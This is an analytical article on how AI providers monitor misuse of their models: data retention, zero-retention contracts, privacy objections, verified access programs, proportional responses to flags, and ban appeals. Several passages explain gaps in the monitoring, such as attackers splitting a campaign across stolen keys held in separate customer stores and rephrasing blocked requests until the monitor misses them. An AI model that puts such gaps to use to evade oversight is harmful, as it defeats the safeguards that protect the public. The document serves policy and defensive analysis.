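| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days | November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic models designated "Advanced AI" | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | November 2026 |

All these providers make exceptions, for example when the law requires longer storage. A 30-day window is long enough to compare the review firm's accounts, but too short to cover a months-long campaign like Hephaestus. Anthropic keeps the safety scores of flagged consumer conversations for up to seven years, but the conversations for only two. A score could therefore count against a user for up to five years after the text that might have explained it is gone.

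### Contracts that forbid storage

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let an outside company store their text. Some sign zero-retention contracts, under which the provider processes a prompt and then discards it. Classifiers still check each interaction as it happens, and Anthropic keeps the results. OpenAI treats billing information and usage statistics separately from customers' content, so a provider can still notice an account that suddenly sends 40 requests an hour all night. But it can't compare Monday's question about the detective novel with Wednesday's.

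On June 9, 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), it did so because it has to analyze requests together to detect espionage campaigns, extortion and jailbreaks that try hundreds of slight variations of a prompt.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays on servers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share more information with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

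Anthropic announced its own version soon afterward. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyze a rolling window of traffic, which the customer can store in its own cloud account. Flags go to the customer, whose staff confirm misuse and clear false alarms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts.

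That arrangement suits a company when an employee misuses the model or its API key has been stolen, because the company wants to know about the misuse. It would work badly if the company itself were the attacker. Separate storage also makes it harder to compare activity across customers. The activist who alternated between stolen keys would leave part of the campaign in each victim's store, and neither announcement explains how the monitors would connect those parts.

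Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention while they wait for the new system, accepting a temporary gap in its monitoring. OpenAI has moved partly in the other direction. It reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for certain models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the content that classifiers flag.

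### Data protection and the civil-liberties objection

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation limits what a company may do with such records when they concern identifiable people. The company needs a legal basis, and may collect only the data its purpose requires and keep it only as long as the purpose lasts. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate interest, but the company has to weigh it against the rights of the people concerned. Conversations about health, religion or politics get extra protection.

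The regulation also covers profiling, which is automated processing that evaluates a person's behavior, reliability or other traits. This includes a monitor that scores people for likely misuse. With some exceptions, people have a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Losing an AI account might have that significant an effect on a translator who depends on it, but probably not on someone who uses it to plan dinners. Linking accounts is also a problem because searching for accounts that share a card or network address processes data about coworkers and family members whom nobody suspects.

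The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argued in December 2025 that police will eventually seek any large store of user data. It is especially worried about "reverse" warrants, in which police start with a place or a search phrase and order a company to find everyone connected with it. EFF asks AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before handing over data and publish how many demands they receive. It says people will otherwise hesitate to ask about abortion pills, protests or an abusive partner.

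This objection is especially strong for cross-account monitors. A tool that can find everyone who asked for one piece of a harmful task could also find everyone who asked about a protest, if a court ordered the company to run that search. Deleting old records helps, but a court can block that too. EFF has criticized an order that made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations users had deleted.

TechSpot reported in August 2026 that a Washington Post review had found chatbot conversations cited as evidence in 12 public court cases over two years. That number is small, and investigators may have found some of the records on someone's phone. AI companies also contact the police themselves. In a 2025 statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police*, OpenAI said that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning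 to hurt others, that the team can ban accounts, and that the company can report to the police cases that involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Futurism asked how OpenAI would guard against someone who makes threats under another person's name to have armed police sent to that person's home.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality is harmful in itself. Some users censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses, while others reveal too much because they wrongly assume nobody else can read their conversations.

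The providers reply that they can monitor conversations without letting staff browse them. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its staff can read the business conversations it retains for its Mythos-class models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Both companies also point to their systems that let customers hold their own data and keys, which leaves the provider with less to hand over.

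This reply is much stronger for businesses than for individuals. A bank can demand its own encryption keys, but someone asking a consumer chatbot about an abusive partner usually can't. Access logs and approved reviewers also protect better against curious employees than against a valid court order. Storing conversations for less time would protect users from both, but monitoring would then miss slower campaigns.

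### Verified access

A service can also learn more about who its users are. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a program for people who defend computer systems. According to OpenAI, the program had three levels by the time of GPT-5.5. Everyone got the standard safeguards, and verified defenders got more precise ones that allowed work such as malware analysis. The third level was a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was the most permissive and came with stronger identity checks and more account controls.

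Anthropic has a similar route to its Mythos models, which are the same as its Fable models but with fewer restrictions on security or biology work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. To apply, an organization gives details of itself and its applicant, describes its security work and confirms that it has the required protections. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days and places the organization in the highest tier it qualifies for. Every organization in the Specialized Access tier also goes through an in-depth review involving the US government. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both programs now give access to its newest Mythos model.

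Verification lets the monitor reliably link a user's sessions, which it may not be able to do across unverified accounts, and gives it someone to contact about them. It also changes the base rate of attackers in each group. Suppose one in 100 accounts that ask for help with attack tools belongs to an attacker, and that 80% of the honest users but only 4% of the attackers pass verification. About one in 2,000 verified accounts then belongs to an attacker, compared with one in 22 of the rest. The service can safely refuse fewer requests from verified users. It can also refuse more requests from everyone else, because this affects fewer honest users, but the honest users who remain unverified will find the service less useful than before.

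Monitoring continues after approval for the cyber program. The program requires data retention by default, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access. Because stolen credentials are a serious risk, members of the Defense tier have until December 15, 2026 to stop using API keys and adopt a login method that resists phishing. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. This limit would have cut short the three-week attack that suspected ShinyHunters members ran with a single stolen key.

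Individuals can apply only for the Defense tier and need a paid plan. Anthropic may reject organizations whose main business isn't defense, whose identity it can't confirm, or that operate where a government could force them to share access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. There are reasons for these criteria, but they will exclude some honest people, such as an independent tester in a country with an intrusive government.

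A user's nationality can affect their access to a model regardless of what they do with it. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organizations. According to Fortune (2026), the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic didn't restore global access to Fable until the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new center of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic has tried to spread the benefits without giving everyone direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how business customers can use the model to scan their own code through a separate product, Claude Security. A small company can get its flaws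 fixed this way, but a researcher doing open-ended research on attacks still needs direct access to the model.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A service should respond to a flag when the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the harm it expects to do:

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the probability that the flagged user is misusing the service, b is the harm the response prevents if they are, and c is the harm it does to an honest user. At the 0.01% false-positive rate in the first table, p is 7.8%. Suppose slowing an account prevents 20 units of harm if the user is misusing the service and does 1 unit of harm if the user is honest. The expected harm prevented is 1.6 units and the expected harm done is 0.9, so slowing is worthwhile. If suspension prevents 100 units but does 50 to an honest user, the expected harm prevented is 7.8 and the expected harm done is 46, so the service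 should wait. Once staff have checked the case and put p at 90%, suspension would prevent an expected 90 units of harm and do 5.

Slowing a user's requests works best against harms that require many of them. A limit of four requests an hour would stretch the review firm's job from about five days to 52 days, but it would hardly affect a reader who needs three answers about a murderer. Asking that reader for context may be more useful. Google may contact Cloud customers for clarification before it suspends them, and an honest customer can often resolve the problem with a one-sentence explanation. Attackers can lie, so context helps most when the service can check it.

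Restricting what the model can do is often less disruptive than closing the account. The publisher could stop its agent from posting on the forum but let it keep searching files. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had a weaker model answer flagged queries, which occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. Even 1% would be far too high a rate for suspensions, but users can accept frequent interventions more easily when they still get an answer. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool. Part of the expected drop came from a rule change that lets users search for software flaws, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy alone.

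When OpenAI flagged GPT-5.5 users' chats for cybersecurity risk, it suggested that they rephrase the request if the flag seemed wrong, or apply for verified access. Rephrasing helps people who worded a request badly, but it also encourages attackers to try again, and repeated attempts can eventually get past a monitor. The service could let honest users rephrase and still count the blocked attempts.

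Google's listed responses for the Gemini API are contacting the user, temporarily limiting use, temporary suspension and, as a last resort, closing the account. OpenAI says it considers the severity of a violation and whether the user has broken the rules before. These criteria work for openly harmful requests, but harm that arises only from many outputs together may never involve an individual violation. Staff then have to judge the whole pattern and be able to explain their decision to a user who can truthfully say that every request was allowed.

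### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

Small error rates add up for individual users too. If someone has one session a day and the monitor falsely flags 0.01% of benign sessions, the chance of at least one false flag in a year is about 3.6%, assuming the errors are independent. With a 1% false-positive rate, the chance is about 97%. A service that suspended people automatically after one flag would eventually suspend many of its regular customers.

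Anthropic has published some figures on its bans, covering late 2025 in Anthropic (2026) and early 2026 in a later update.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Successful appeals amounted to only 0.4% of the bans in early 2026, but about 97% of banned accounts didn't appeal, so this figure isn't the error rate. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably far too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and many of the accounts may have been fake. The totals also include bans for using Claude from an unsupported region. Still, the share of appeals that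 succeeded tripled as bans rose almost eightfold, so Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to reverse bans.

An appeal helps only if someone can correct the decision. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes support staff as saying they couldn't reopen a final decision, even one made before a broader fix. Nobody has confirmed the account. If it is accurate, people who appealed before the fix were worse off than those who waited until after it.

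Aggregate harm makes appeals especially difficult. A user can explain one odd prompt, but not why their account resembles 300 others they have never heard of. If the company explains the resemblance, it may teach real attackers what to change. A reviewer who hasn't seen the original flag but can read the stored conversations could check the case without revealing the method. Suspending a business account may cut off thousands of innocent customers. If a thief is using the business's key, revoking that key does much less damage than closing the account.

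### Where banned users go

A ban removes an account, but the person behind it can open another or move to a different model, as several of the attackers in the documented cases did. They still have to spend time and money to do so, and if the other model is weaker, they may lose help they can't easily replace. They will lose less as open-weight models improve. The company also loses sight of the person after the move, which is a reason to watch some accounts for a while before closing them. If the accounts are collecting training data, each extra day gives the operator more answers but may also reveal the rest of the network. Waiting is much harder to justify if the accounts are being used to attack a hospital.

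Companies can make it harder to move between services by warning one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the Kenyan and dating-app cases, and by sharing indicators such as network addresses, payment details or a recurring prompt. But sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly blocks a university's network address and three others do the same, the students lose access to four services and have to appeal to each. Companies can avoid this by checking their own records when they receive an indicator, instead of automatically banning every account that matches it.
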